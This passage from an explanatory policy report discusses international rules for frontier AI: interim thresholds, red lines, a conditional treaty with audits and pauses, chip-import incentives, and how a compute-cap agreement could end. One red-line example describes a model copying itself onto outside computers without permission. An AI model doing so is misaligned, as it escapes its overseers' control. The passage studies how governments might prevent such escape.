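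Interim qualitative thresholds would be the easiest to adopt, especially if crossing one led only to notification and a meeting. The Centre for Future Generations drafted examples before the Paris summit, describing three capabilities. A group of willing governments could start without the United States and China, at least for models that their own companies build. The danger is that the interim thresholds become permanent and nobody turns the descriptions into measurements.

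A red line is much stricter, because it applies however well the developer has secured the model. One example would be a ban on any model that can copy itself onto outside computers without permission. Finke notes that some authors want humanity never to develop AI beyond certain levels of capability. Such a rule is simple to state, and it avoids arguments about whether safeguards are good enough. But governments would still have to choose a test, and developers would have to run it during training. A red line is also a single policy for everyone, so by Gilligan's argument a large group would probably either set it very high or lose its most reluctant members.

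Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers who train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would face outside audits of the model, their security and their internal management. A network of government institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. As under the EU AI Act, computing power would only determine whom to examine. Giving the institutes power over companies would be the larger step, because the existing Network has no such power.

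Such a treaty would have to give countries a reason to join. Belfield proposes letting countries import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency has certified their rules on frontier models. This resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. It might work well on countries that depend on imported chips, but it gives the leading chip exporters much less reason to accept limits.

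Finke asks how an agreement that caps the computing power used in AI training would end. Governments may refuse to sign if they fear that the cap will outlast the danger. In Finke's survey of arms control and environmental treaties, none sets out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement, so there is little precedent to copy. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before the technology is safe. A council of safety experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not trust it.

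Finke recommends a compromise in which the cap would apply for a fixed period and a new organisation, founded at the start, would then specify when development could safely continue. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly starts to catch up. A disputed withdrawal could still cause trouble, as North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

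Like the Seoul ministers, Finke leaves the hardest criteria for later. Developers were free to train ever larger models while the Seoul governments looked for a threshold, but under Finke's proposal the cap would already be in force during that work, so governments that wanted to resume would have a reason to finish it.
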